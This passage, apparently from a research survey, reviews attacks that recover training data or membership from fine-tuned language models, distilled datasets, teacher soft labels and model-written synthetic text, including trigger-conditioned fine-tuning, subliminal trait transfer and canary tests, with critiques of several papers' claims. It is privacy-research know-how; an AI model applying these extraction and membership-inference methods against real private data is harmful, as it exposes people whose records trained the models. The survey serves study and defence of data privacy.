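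Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data hides its subject less than these results suggest, because output probabilities can still reveal the subject when average activity does not. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also run both models on unrelated web text. At each position, they list the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then pick the tokens listed most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the activity method at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning example. In a model fine-tuned on both baking and programming, they separated the two subjects. They also found a group of tokens in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents.

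Some specific facts come out as well. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, generate text from the difference between the two models. They choose each token $x_t$ according to

$$(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t) - \beta\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t),$$

where $p_{\text{ft}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models give the token after the text so far, and $\beta$ is usually 1. This favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The text starts from nothing or from a single word such as "The", so the attacker doesn't have to guess the subject.

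Brzozowski and colleagues tested 20 models fine-tuned on artificial documents about five sets of false facts. A language model summarised 50 generated texts per model, and a second graded the summary. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 for 16 of the 20 models. A grade of 4 required at least two exact details, such as drug names or vote counts. The activity method averaged 2.42 on the same models. The new method also recovered prompt templates word for word from models fine-tuned on existing reasoning datasets.

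Text generated from all five kinds of fine-tuned model also mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert whose name the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing. In four of the document sets, between 25% and 56% of documents mentioned her. In the set about baking, only 0.5% did, yet she appeared in 49% of the texts generated from models trained on that set. How often a detail appears in the output is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often it appears in the training data. These tests also reward recovering facts that recur across many documents, so they give little indication of whether an attacker could recover a document that appeared once.

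*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. The adapter was trained on 4,660 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to bring up a different topic whenever a message began with a secret code. It learned to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" With Qwen3-4B, its answers on 100 other copies averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly. A second adapter scored 4.22 at recovering the headlines behind 100 invented news stories.

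Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the first three digits of the secret code. It was wrong for all 100 held-out copies of each of five models, even though those digits were in the fine-tuning data and the models had learned to respond to them. An adapter that can describe a model's behaviour may still be unable to report the exact text that triggers it, which Goel and colleagues suspect is a harder problem.

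### Verbatim text from prompts

Prompting a model can recover exact sentences from its training data, where SELECT finds only substitutes. The standard test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues correctly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley et al., 2025) used 50 tokens as the prompt and counted the next 50 as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing them exactly. Most of the 14 models tested had memorised little of most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book when given the book's first few words. Rates for ordinary text are much lower. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley et al., 2026) reports that 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences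 could be extracted exactly from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% if small differences were allowed. Earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the method. Prompting therefore works for only a small and uneven share of the data, and the standard test assumes that the attacker already has the start of each passage.

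A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this by asking models to repeat text already in the prompt. Capable models do so about equally well whether or not the text was in their training data. The paper recommends measuring how often a model reproduces similar text from outside the training set, and counting a passage as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than that comparison can explain.

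The weights may also contain traces of training text that ordinary prompting misses. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the model further, rewarding it for correctly completing candidate passages. Passages from the original training set should become easier to complete than new ones. They score the test by how often it ranks a training passage above a new one, so guessing gives 50%. The extra training raised the score from 73.6% to 78.4% on books and from 81.5% to 92.4% on scientific papers. In both cases the new passages were also more recent, so the test may partly have detected their age. On Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce that difference, the extra training raised the score from 54.3% to 60.6%.

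The extra training improved reconstruction much less. On books, the best of 32 completions contained 5.7% of the short word sequences in the true text, up from 4.9%.

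## Does a distilled dataset hide the data it was made from?

An owner can keep the weights and the training data private and release a distilled dataset instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced distillation in *Dataset Distillation*, where they compressed the 60,000 MNIST training images into 10 artificial ones. The artificial images don't have to look like digits, as long as a network trained on them learns to recognise digits. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Turning Black Box into White Box* that distilled images tend to look like noise, which has encouraged the belief that they are safe to share.

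The linear classifier from the earlier worked example shows how distillation can hide data. The single point $(1,1)$ gave the same weights as the three training points, so it is a perfect distillation of them for this classifier. It is the average of two of those points, and it would not change if the third were somewhere else off the margin.

### Matching gradients and trajectories

Write $D$ for the real dataset, with $n$ examples, and $S$ for the distilled one, with a much smaller number $m$. The losses on the two datasets are $\mathcal{L}_D$ and $\mathcal{L}_S$. Wang and colleagues' original method solves a two-level problem:

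$$\min_{S}\ \mathcal{L}_D\big(\theta(S)\big), \qquad \theta(S) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_S(\theta).$$

The inner level trains a network on the distilled images. The outer level measures that network's loss on the real data and adjusts the distilled pixels to lower it. Computing each adjustment requires tracing the effect of every pixel through a whole training run, which takes a lot of time and memory.

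Gradient matching compares single training steps instead. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, give its objective as

$$\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t)\big)\right],$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. A network starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and trains on the distilled images. At each step, the method computes the gradient that the real data would give at the same weights, then adjusts the distilled images to bring their gradient closer to it. Averaging over many random starts produces images that work for more than one network. *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) notes that if the gradients matched, both datasets would send the network along the same path. In practice small mismatches remain, and they can add up over a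 long run.

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore match longer stretches of training. The owner trains many networks on the real data and saves each one's weights after every pass through the data. The method picks a saved checkpoint $\theta^*_t$ and trains from there on the distilled images for $N$ steps, reaching weights $\hat\theta_{t+N}$. It compares these with the weights that the original network reached after $M$ steps on the real data, where $M$ is much larger than $N$:

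$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}.$$

This loss is 1 if training on the distilled images leaves the weights at the checkpoint, and 0 if it takes them exactly where the real data took them. The aim is thus to find artificial data that move the weights where the real data would. Cazenavette and colleagues also tried matching the networks' outputs instead of their weights, but saw no clear improvement.

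SimuDy, the attack that simulates a training run, solves almost the same problem. The main difference is the number of images. SimuDy works best with more dummy images than training images, and it produced some blends when it had fewer. A distilled dataset nearly always has far fewer images than the training set. Trajectory matching also uses many training runs, which favours images that work across all of them over images that match the details of one.

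A small convolutional network trained on distilled CIFAR-10 images reached 46.3% accuracy with one image per class, 65.3% with ten, and 71.6% with fifty. Training on all 50,000 real images gave 84.8%, and training on ten random real images per class gave 26.0%.

*The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes later variants that flatten the trajectories, straighten them, or vary the length of each stretch. Other work closes the accuracy gap by distilling to more images. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) reports that small distilled sets work best when they match the early part of training, while larger sets benefit from matching the late part. According to Chen and colleagues, a network trained on this method's distilled version of CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class, reaches 85.5% accuracy, slightly higher than one trained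 on the real data. This difference in stage may matter for privacy because, late in training, hard examples have the most influence on a network's weights. A large distilled set may therefore carry more information about unusual examples than a small one.

The starting images may matter more. Cazenavette and colleagues' algorithm starts each distilled image as a real training image and then modifies it.

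### Reconstruction with too few candidates

Loo and colleagues tested their reconstruction attack with fewer candidate images than there were training images. They trained a wide, linearised network on 500 animal and vehicle photographs and searched for only 20 images. A few of the results were training images, but the rest looked more like averages of a class. A new network trained on these 20 images was still nearly as accurate as one trained on all 500.

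They then proved that reconstruction and one form of distillation minimise closely related losses. That form is called kernel inducing points, or KIP. It avoids the inner level of the two-level problem by using the neural tangent kernel, which compares two images through the dot product of their gradients. Let $K_{DS}$ be the table of kernel values between real and distilled images, $K_{SS}$ the table among distilled images, and $y_D$ and $y_S$ the two sets of labels. An infinitely wide network trained on $S$ with the squared loss makes the following errors on the real images:

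$$e = y_D - K_{DS}K_{SS}^{-1}y_S.$$

KIP adjusts the distilled images to minimise $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$.

With coefficients $\alpha$ for the real images and $\beta$ for the candidates, the infinite-width reconstruction loss is, in matrix form,

$$\alpha^\top K_{DD}\,\alpha - 2\,\alpha^\top K_{DS}\,\beta + \beta^\top K_{SS}\,\beta.$$

If the network's starting outputs are zero, training to convergence gives $\alpha = K_{DD}^{-1}y_D$, and the matching labels for the candidates satisfy $\beta = K_{SS}^{-1}y_S$. Substituting these and completing the square gives

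$$e^\top K_{DD}^{-1}\,e \;+\; \beta^\top\big(K_{SS}-K_{SD}K_{DD}^{-1}K_{DS}\big)\,\beta.$$

The first term contains the same prediction errors as KIP but weights them by how similar the real images are to one another. The second term measures how far the candidates' gradients lie outside the space spanned by the real images' gradients. It is zero if every candidate is a training image, but it can also be zero for blends of training images. For a linear classifier with training points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the single candidate $(1,1)$ is a perfect distillation even though it matches neither training point. Both terms are zero because the candidate predicts both labels correctly and its gradient is the average of the real ones.

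Loo and colleagues turned the reconstruction loss into a distillation method called RKIP. The table gives test accuracy after distilling 500 images to 20. In the row for reconstruction from weights, the distilled images come only from a trained network's starting and final weights, so an attacker could produce them without seeing the real data.

| Training data | Digits, finite network | Digits, infinite width | Photographs, finite network | Photographs, infinite width |
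|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 images | 92.9% | 93.2% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| KIP | 57.4% | 91.5% | 35.3% | 71.0% |
| RKIP | 89.6% | 91.4% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
| Reconstruction from weights | 88.5% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| 20 random real images | 73.5% | 74.1% | 70.4% | 70.8% |

Images reconstructed from weights are far more useful for training than random ones when the data are digits, but the evidence is weak for photographs. In finite networks, 20 random CIFAR-10 images give accuracy within two percentage points of the distilled ones, and the results varied by one to four points between runs. The two-class task is also easy, so distillation can't improve much on random images.

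KIP's distilled images work well at infinite width but fail in finite networks. Loo and colleagues suggest this is because KIP lacks the second term, which is the only thing that keeps distilled images close to the real ones. That closeness also reduces privacy, as RKIP, which includes the term, occasionally reproduced a training image, while KIP did not.

### The dispute over "privacy for free"

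Dong and colleagues proposed distillation as a privacy measure. In their example, a shop photographs its customers and wants an outside server to train a model. The shop distils the photographs and sends only the distilled images to the server. An attacker who has those images and the trained model tries to determine whether a particular photograph was in the original dataset.

Their proof covers distribution matching, a faster method that doesn't train a network on the distilled images. It passes images through randomly chosen feature extractors $\psi$, such as untrained networks, and matches the average features of the two datasets:

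$$\min_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\psi(s_j)\right\|^2.$$

The method treats each class separately. If the extractors are linear, only the average image of a class matters. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the real images and $\bar{s}$ the average of the images from which distillation starts. Each starting image $s_j$ then becomes

$$s_j^* = s_j + \bar{x} - \bar{s}.$$

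Removing one real image changes $\bar{x}$, and therefore every distilled image, by an amount proportional to $1/n$. This changes the total loss over $m$ distilled images by an amount at most proportional to $m/n$. Dong and colleagues assume that training on $S$ produces weights $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)}$. Under this assumption, removing one example changes the distribution of trained weights by an amount of order $m/n$, which is small when the distilled set is 1% of the original size. The result does not apply when distillation starts from real images.

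The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Later that year, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) disputed both the proof and the experiments.

They point out that the linear version of the method does almost nothing. If distillation starts from a random sample of real images, the sample's average is already close to $\bar{x}$, so the distilled images are nearly identical to the real ones. If it starts from noise, the result is the same noise centred on $\bar{x}$. Neither set of distilled images would train a noticeably better classifier than the images it started from, so the proof covers a method that nobody would use.

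Carlini and colleagues also object that the assumption about training provides the privacy by itself. If the loss on each example is bounded, choosing weights with probability proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)}$ is a standard differentially private procedure called the exponential mechanism, but ordinary training doesn't choose weights this way.

Another gap is that the proof covers the trained model but not the distilled images, which the attacker also has. By the formula above, the average distilled image equals $\bar{x}$. An attacker who knew $n$ and every real image in the class except one could therefore compute the missing image exactly, as $n\bar{x}$ minus the sum of the others. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker with that much knowledge.

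The experimental dispute concerns a score called the attack advantage. An attacker guesses whether each image was in the training data, and the advantage is twice the amount by which their accuracy exceeds 50%, so perfect guessing scores 100%. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Dong and colleagues, distillation seemed to remove almost all of the risk. They measured an advantage of 1.06% (± 1.20 points) when distribution matching started from noise, compared with 92.8% when they trained on a random 1% of the real images.

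But the two figures came from different tests. For distillation, the attacker had to classify members and non-members of the whole original dataset, while Dong and colleagues tested the baseline only on the sampled images and an equal number left out of the sample. When Carlini and colleagues tested the baseline on the whole dataset, its advantage fell to 1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for distillation. Yet the baseline exposes 1% of the photographs completely. It scores well on this test only because the other 99% have no influence on the model. A low average advantage is therefore poor evidence that a distilled dataset hides the data it was made from.

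Dong and colleagues had themselves found that distillation from real starting images leaks information about those images. On CIFAR-10, with a distilled set 1% of the original size, the advantage for detecting the starting images was 64%. On Fashion-MNIST it was 84%, compared with 21% for a model trained directly on real images. They suggest choosing starting images whose membership is hard to infer.

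They also compared distillation with generators that have a differential privacy guarantee, using an "empirical" privacy parameter of about 2.3. In the formal guarantee, this parameter is written $\varepsilon$, and smaller is stricter. They estimated theirs from the logarithm of an attack's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. With enough statistical care, this gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, but not an upper bound. The estimate can also be low despite severe leaks. Suppose an attack is always right about an identifiable tenth of the dataset and guesses at random about the rest. Its true positive rate is 55% and its false positive rate is 45%, so the estimate is only 0.2.

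To test a harder case, Carlini and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image left in one class and the other with two images left in that class. They distilled both versions many times, trained models on the results, and could always tell which version a model came from. They designed the example to be difficult, but a medical dataset could easily include a disease with only one or two patients.

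Distillation also reduced accuracy. A model trained on the distilled CIFAR-10 images was 59% accurate, compared with over 96% for the best models trained on all the data. Carlini and colleagues trained the same network with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$ and reached 61%, with an attack advantage of 2.8%. Earlier work with better-suited networks had reached 64% to 66% at $\varepsilon = 2$, with an advantage below 0.8%.

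The reply leaves no good evidence that distribution matching protects privacy better than random sampling. The reply doesn't show that typical examples leak when distillation starts from noise, since neither side's attacks could detect such leaks.

### The Information Revelation Attack

Chen and colleagues argue that newer distillation methods leak much more, because trajectory matching stores information in the distilled images about the path the weights took during training. In their Information Revelation Attack, an owner has trained a model on real data and published only a distilled dataset. The attacker has this distilled dataset and an auxiliary dataset of similar images.

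The attacker first identifies the owner's distillation method and network architecture. To do this, they distil the auxiliary data with every combination of five trajectory-matching methods and four architectures, train networks on the results, and record how the training loss falls over 100 passes. They then train a small classifier to identify the combination from the loss curve. In most tests, it picked the right one of the 20 combinations over 75% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that distilled data carry a signature of the method that produced them, but identifying the method does not in itself reveal anyone's data.

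The attacker next trains a local model on the published images, using the inferred architecture, and treats it as a copy of the owner's model. The attacker can read the outputs of every layer of the copy, not just the last, and feed them into a second classifier that predicts membership. Leaving out the hidden layers lowered this classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 67%.

Finally, the attacker generates candidate images with a pair of diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. One predicts the noise to remove and the other predicts the clean picture. The attacker trains both on the auxiliary data and uses the local model to guide the second. One guiding loss rewards pictures that the local model assigns to a chosen class $c$. The other uses the local model's weights $\tau_i$ after each pass $i$ through the distilled data:

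$$\frac{\|\eta\,\nabla\ell(c, \hat{x};\tau_i)\|^2}{\|\tau_{i+1}-\tau_i\|^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the generated picture $\hat{x}$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Chen and colleagues describe this as steering the pictures towards the training path stored in the distilled data. As printed, however, the formula ignores the direction of that path. It is smallest when the gradient is zero, so it simply rewards pictures that the local model already classifies confidently.

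The table gives some of the results for data distilled with ResNet-18. SelMatch is a trajectory-matching method that starts from selected real images and updates only part of the set. Guessing would give 50% in the membership column and 0.1% in the next.

| Real data | Distillation method | Distilled images per class | Local model's test accuracy | Membership accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Generated images given the target class |
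|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cazenavette and colleagues | 100 | 54.6% | 70% | 3.2% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cazenavette and colleagues | 1,000 | 64.3% | 82% | 19.9% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | SelMatch | 100 | 78.2% | 88% | 45.7% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SelMatch | 1,000 | 83.2% | 94% | 74.8% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SelMatch | 100 | 55.4% | 83% | 27.5% | 62% |
| TinyImageNet | SelMatch | 50 | 41.8% | 79% | 16.1% | 36% |

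In the last column, Chen and colleagues count a generated image as a recovered member if a model trained on the real data gives it the target class. This doesn't measure reconstruction, because a good classifier would also recognise, for example, most cat photographs that weren't in the training data. Their definition of inversion requires each generated image to be within a set distance of a real one, but their experiments don't test this.

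They do report the distance from each generated image to the nearest real image, measured in the classifier's features. With both guiding losses, the distance fell from 1,048 to 489, while the share of images classified as the target class rose from 47% to 94%. The class reward alone reduced the distance to 593 and raised the share to 91%. A smaller distance may mean only that the images have become more typical of their class. Interpreting it would require the same measurement for real photographs that weren't in the training set.

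The membership results would be more worrying, but the test's description makes them hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues distilled 80% of the training images and put the other 20% in the auxiliary dataset "as the member samples". Those 20% can't have influenced the distilled data, so no attack could detect their influence. If the non-members came from the rest of the auxiliary data, the attack's classifier may have learned to tell two image collections apart. For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary data came from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. If the description is wrong and the classifier did train on images used in distillation, the attacker needed a supply of known members, which an outsider wouldn't normally have.

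Membership accuracy rose with the local model's test accuracy, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that better distilled data leak more. But a better model also has more informative hidden layers, which would help separate two collections. Training the local model on data distilled from entirely different photographs of the same classes would help settle which explanation is right. If the attack still worked, it would not be detecting the owner's examples.

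### Do similar weights reveal the examples?

Chen and colleagues explain their results by saying that distilled data give the local model weights similar to the owner's. They don't report a direct comparison of the weights, and their experiments are evidence against this explanation. Every local model in the membership tests was a ResNet-18, even when the owner had used a different architecture. A ResNet-18 can't have the same weights as an AlexNet, which has a different layout. Yet with 1,000 SelMatch images per class, membership accuracy was 93% for data distilled with AlexNet and 94% for data distilled with ResNet-18.

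Even when the architectures match, there is little reason to expect the new network's weights to resemble the owner's. Trajectory matching brings a network close to the owner's weights if the network starts from one of the owner's checkpoints. Someone who downloads the distilled images has no checkpoint, so they start from new random weights. Separate runs usually end with different weights, even on identical data.

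For theoretical support, Chen and colleagues cite Haim and colleagues for the claim that networks trained on the same data tend to converge to a first-order stationary point. But Vardi and colleagues' two-unit example shows that two networks can converge to different stationary points.

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem of their own, which compares two networks that start from the same weights. Their datasets have the same size and differ only by a shift of less than $\delta$ in each example. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the distance between the weights is at most

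$$\big((1+\eta c)^t-1\big)\,\delta,$$

where $c$ depends on the network and its data. This limit grows exponentially with the length of training. Even if $\eta c$ were only 0.01, it would be about 21,000 times $\delta$ after 1,000 steps. The theorem helps to explain why similar distilled datasets produce similar loss curves, but it doesn't cover a distilled dataset and the much larger real one.

Even if the weights did match, the local model's weights would still depend only on the distilled images, the attacker's settings and random numbers. Training may make a pattern in the distilled images easier to detect, but it can't add information about the real data. The local model was trained on the distilled images, so an attacker who inverted its stationarity equation would be trying to recover images they already have.

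A distilled dataset that reproduces the weights exactly would expose the real examples if the weights determine those examples. In the very wide cubic networks that Shen and colleagues studied, the weights determine every example on the margin. Any dataset covered by their theorem that reproduced those weights would have to contain these examples, so publishing it would expose them. Similarly, Loo and colleagues' theorem implies that, at infinite width, a smaller dataset can reproduce the change in the weights exactly only if the images it leaves out didn't affect that change. But if a few artificial images can reproduce the weights exactly, as $(1,1)$ does for the linear classifier, then the weights don't determine the real examples.

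In practice, distillation achieves only an approximate match, which may require only aggregate information about the original data. The gradient of the total loss is a sum over all the examples, and many different datasets have nearly the same sum. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) interprets gradient matching as matching weighted averages of local image features. An average over two photographs can reveal a great deal about them, as in Carlini and colleagues' test, but an average over 5,000 reveals little about most of them.

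A smaller dataset must discard some information, but the number of images is a poor guide to how much. Ten CIFAR-sized images stored as 32-bit numbers take up as much space as 40 ordinary photographs with 8 bits per colour value. That isn't enough space for 50,000 photographs, but it could in principle hold a few complete ones. In Chen and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 test, the owner distilled 40,000 photographs into 10,000 images. Stored as 32-bit numbers, those images take up the same space as the originals, so storage alone doesn't force the method to discard anything.

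Removing the examples that are easiest to reconstruct doesn't necessarily protect the others. Loo and colleagues trained a network on 900 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20 easiest to reconstruct from its weights, trained a new network on the rest, and repeated the process. Other images became easy to reconstruct each time, even though the researchers made the network narrower as the dataset shrank.

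## Do synthetic data and teacher labels pass on training data?

A model's owner may keep the weights private but still release the model's outputs, such as labels for a set of examples or new text in the style of the training data. The owner computes these outputs from the weights, so they can't reveal more about the training data than the weights do. They may reveal far less, depending on the kind of output.

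### Answers that the student never trained on

A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives the model's probability for every class. Developers use soft labels to train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher's raw outputs for $c$ classes are $z_1, \dots, z_c$, the soft label for class $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the soft label spreads probability across the classes. A low temperature puts nearly all of it on the top class, so the soft label is almost a hard one.

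Suppose a two-class linear teacher has weights $w = (1,-2)$ and gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. It has memorised the labels of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,1)$. The owner publishes only the first two examples, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.12. Inverting the formula gives outputs of 1 and $-2$, which are the teacher's weights. The output for $(3,1)$ is therefore $3 - 2 = 1$, so its label is positive. Hard labels would reveal only the signs of the two weights. Weights of $(1,-4)$ have the same signs but put $(3,1)$ in the negative class.

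*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tested this effect on random inputs with random labels. These data contain no rule, so a student can beat guessing on held-out examples only by learning what the teacher memorised. A linear teacher with $d$ weights can memorise up to about $2d$ random two-class labels, but $d$ soft labels are enough to determine its weights. In a test with 1,600 weights and about 2,000 memorised examples, a student given the teacher's outputs for 80% of the examples classified at least 99% of the rest correctly.

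In GPT-2, soft labels leaked some of the teacher's memorised data. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on its soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Another experiment separated memorised answers from general rules. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums in arithmetic modulo 113, and stopped some of them before they had learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students trained on enough soft labels from these teachers correctly answered all the sums that their teacher had trained on but they had not. On sums that the teacher had never trained on, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher made no difference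 to the student's performance.

The small probabilities in a soft label carry much of its information. In networks with one hidden layer, setting the smallest ones to zero reduced the students' accuracy on held-out examples. An owner who publishes only the top few probabilities may therefore leak less.

These students recover only the labels of held-out examples, so someone must already have an example's input to get its label. The leak resembles learning a patient's diagnosis from the rest of their record. The experimental setup also makes leakage more likely, because the teachers memorised their data and the students trained on examples from the same private set.

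### Membership inference on student models

In a more cautious arrangement, the owner trains the teacher on private data but trains the student only on the teacher's labels for other, non-sensitive examples. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this protects the teacher's training set from membership inference.

Their attack repeats the procedure many times, including a given private example in about half of the teachers' training sets. It records each student's output on that example, then fits one bell curve to the outputs from runs that included the example and another to the outputs from runs that did not. The membership score for a new student is the ratio of the two curves' heights at that student's output on the example.

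Distillation reduced the attack's average accuracy, but some examples gained almost no protection. For the least protected 5%, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a dataset of shopping records and less than 4 on one of hospital records. These figures alone don't support the claim by Jagielski and colleagues that a "large fraction" of examples remained nearly as vulnerable as before. But the average does hide the people at greatest risk, as it did in the dispute over distilled images.

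Information about a private image can reach the student through the teacher's labels for other images. In one example, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a private image of a red parrot was in the teacher's training set by looking only at the teacher's labels for ten other images. Only two of the ten were birds. The others had similar red colors, and training on the parrot made the teacher rate them as more likely to be birds.

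Near-duplicates of private images in the student's training set increased the leak. Temperature had a smaller effect, in the same direction as in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments. When the attack misclassified one non-member in a thousand as a member, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of members it identified by a factor of about four.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than such numbers, then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, leaving out the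 instruction. Some students then name the teacher's animal as their favourite far more often than they did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. The student then takes one small step to bring its output on some input $x$ closer to the teacher's. With the squared loss, the two outputs differ by about $\Delta\cdot\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x)$, so the student's step is about

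$$\eta\,\big(\Delta\cdot\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x)\big)\,\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x).$$

The dot product of this step with $\Delta$ is

$$\eta\,\big(\Delta\cdot\nabla\Phi(\theta_0;x)\big)^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If $\Delta$ came from a gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, unless the dot product is zero. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the expression is no longer a square and can be negative.

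The same effect appears in a small digit classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network with ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to classify MNIST digits also changes its extra outputs, because they share the network's earlier layers. The student learns to match only those extra outputs, on artificial inputs, without any MNIST images, labels or digit outputs. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, with three extra outputs, the student classified more than 50% of real test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. A student whose starting weights differed from the teacher's did not show this effect.

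In language models, too, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. Tang and colleagues found very little transfer between Pythia models that shared only their training text, although their OLMo models were a partial exception.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is strongest with a medium-sized LoRA adapter and disappears when they fine-tune all the weights. The effect also depends on the prompt. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50% after, but in only 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

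In these experiments, the teacher passes on traits rather than training examples. In the number experiment, the teacher's preference for cats comes from an instruction, so there is no private document about cats to recover. The student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's exact one, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found for preferences such as a favourite colour.

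The theorem does suggest a possible way to recover training examples. Loo and colleagues' attack reconstructs examples from the change in a network's weights, which for the teacher is $\Delta$, and each of the teacher's outputs gives a little information about $\Delta$. Someone with the starting weights and the teacher's outputs on enough varied inputs could in principle rebuild $\Delta$ and apply the attack to it. The subliminal learning experiments don't test this.

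### Planted sequences in model-written text

Researchers test generated text for leaks by planting artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles, then had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each test and planted about half of them, each several times.

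The attacker has the synthetic text and has to decide which canaries the owner planted. The best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words. If $C(\cdot)$ is the number of times a word or pair appears in the synthetic text and $V$ is the number of distinct words, the estimated probability that word $b$ follows word $a$ is

$$\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}.$$

The attacker multiplies these probabilities to get a score for the whole canary, then divides this score by the average score from four reference datasets, which come from models trained with and without the canary. This stops common phrases from looking like leaks.

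The table shows how often each attack ranked a planted canary above an unplanted one, with 12 repeats per canary. Guessing would give 50%.

| Canary | With access to the model | With synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 91.1% | 74.1% |
| Unusual text among film reviews | 99.9% | 62.0% |
| Real news articles | 99.3% | 67.6% |
| Unusual text among news articles | 99.6% | 65.4% |

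Unusual training text is easy to detect in the model but harder to detect in its writing, because a model asked for a film review is unlikely to reproduce it. Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. With 16 repeats, the best of these raised the score to 76.0% for film reviews and 71.6% for news. But news canaries with a ten-word ordinary beginning were harder to detect than those with none. Even the best film-review canaries were hard to identify with confidence, since the attack found only 6.9% of the planted ones when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unplanted ones.

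A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. Little of the leak was verbatim. On average, 4.9 of the four-word sequences in a 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was planted, compared with 4.1 when it was not.

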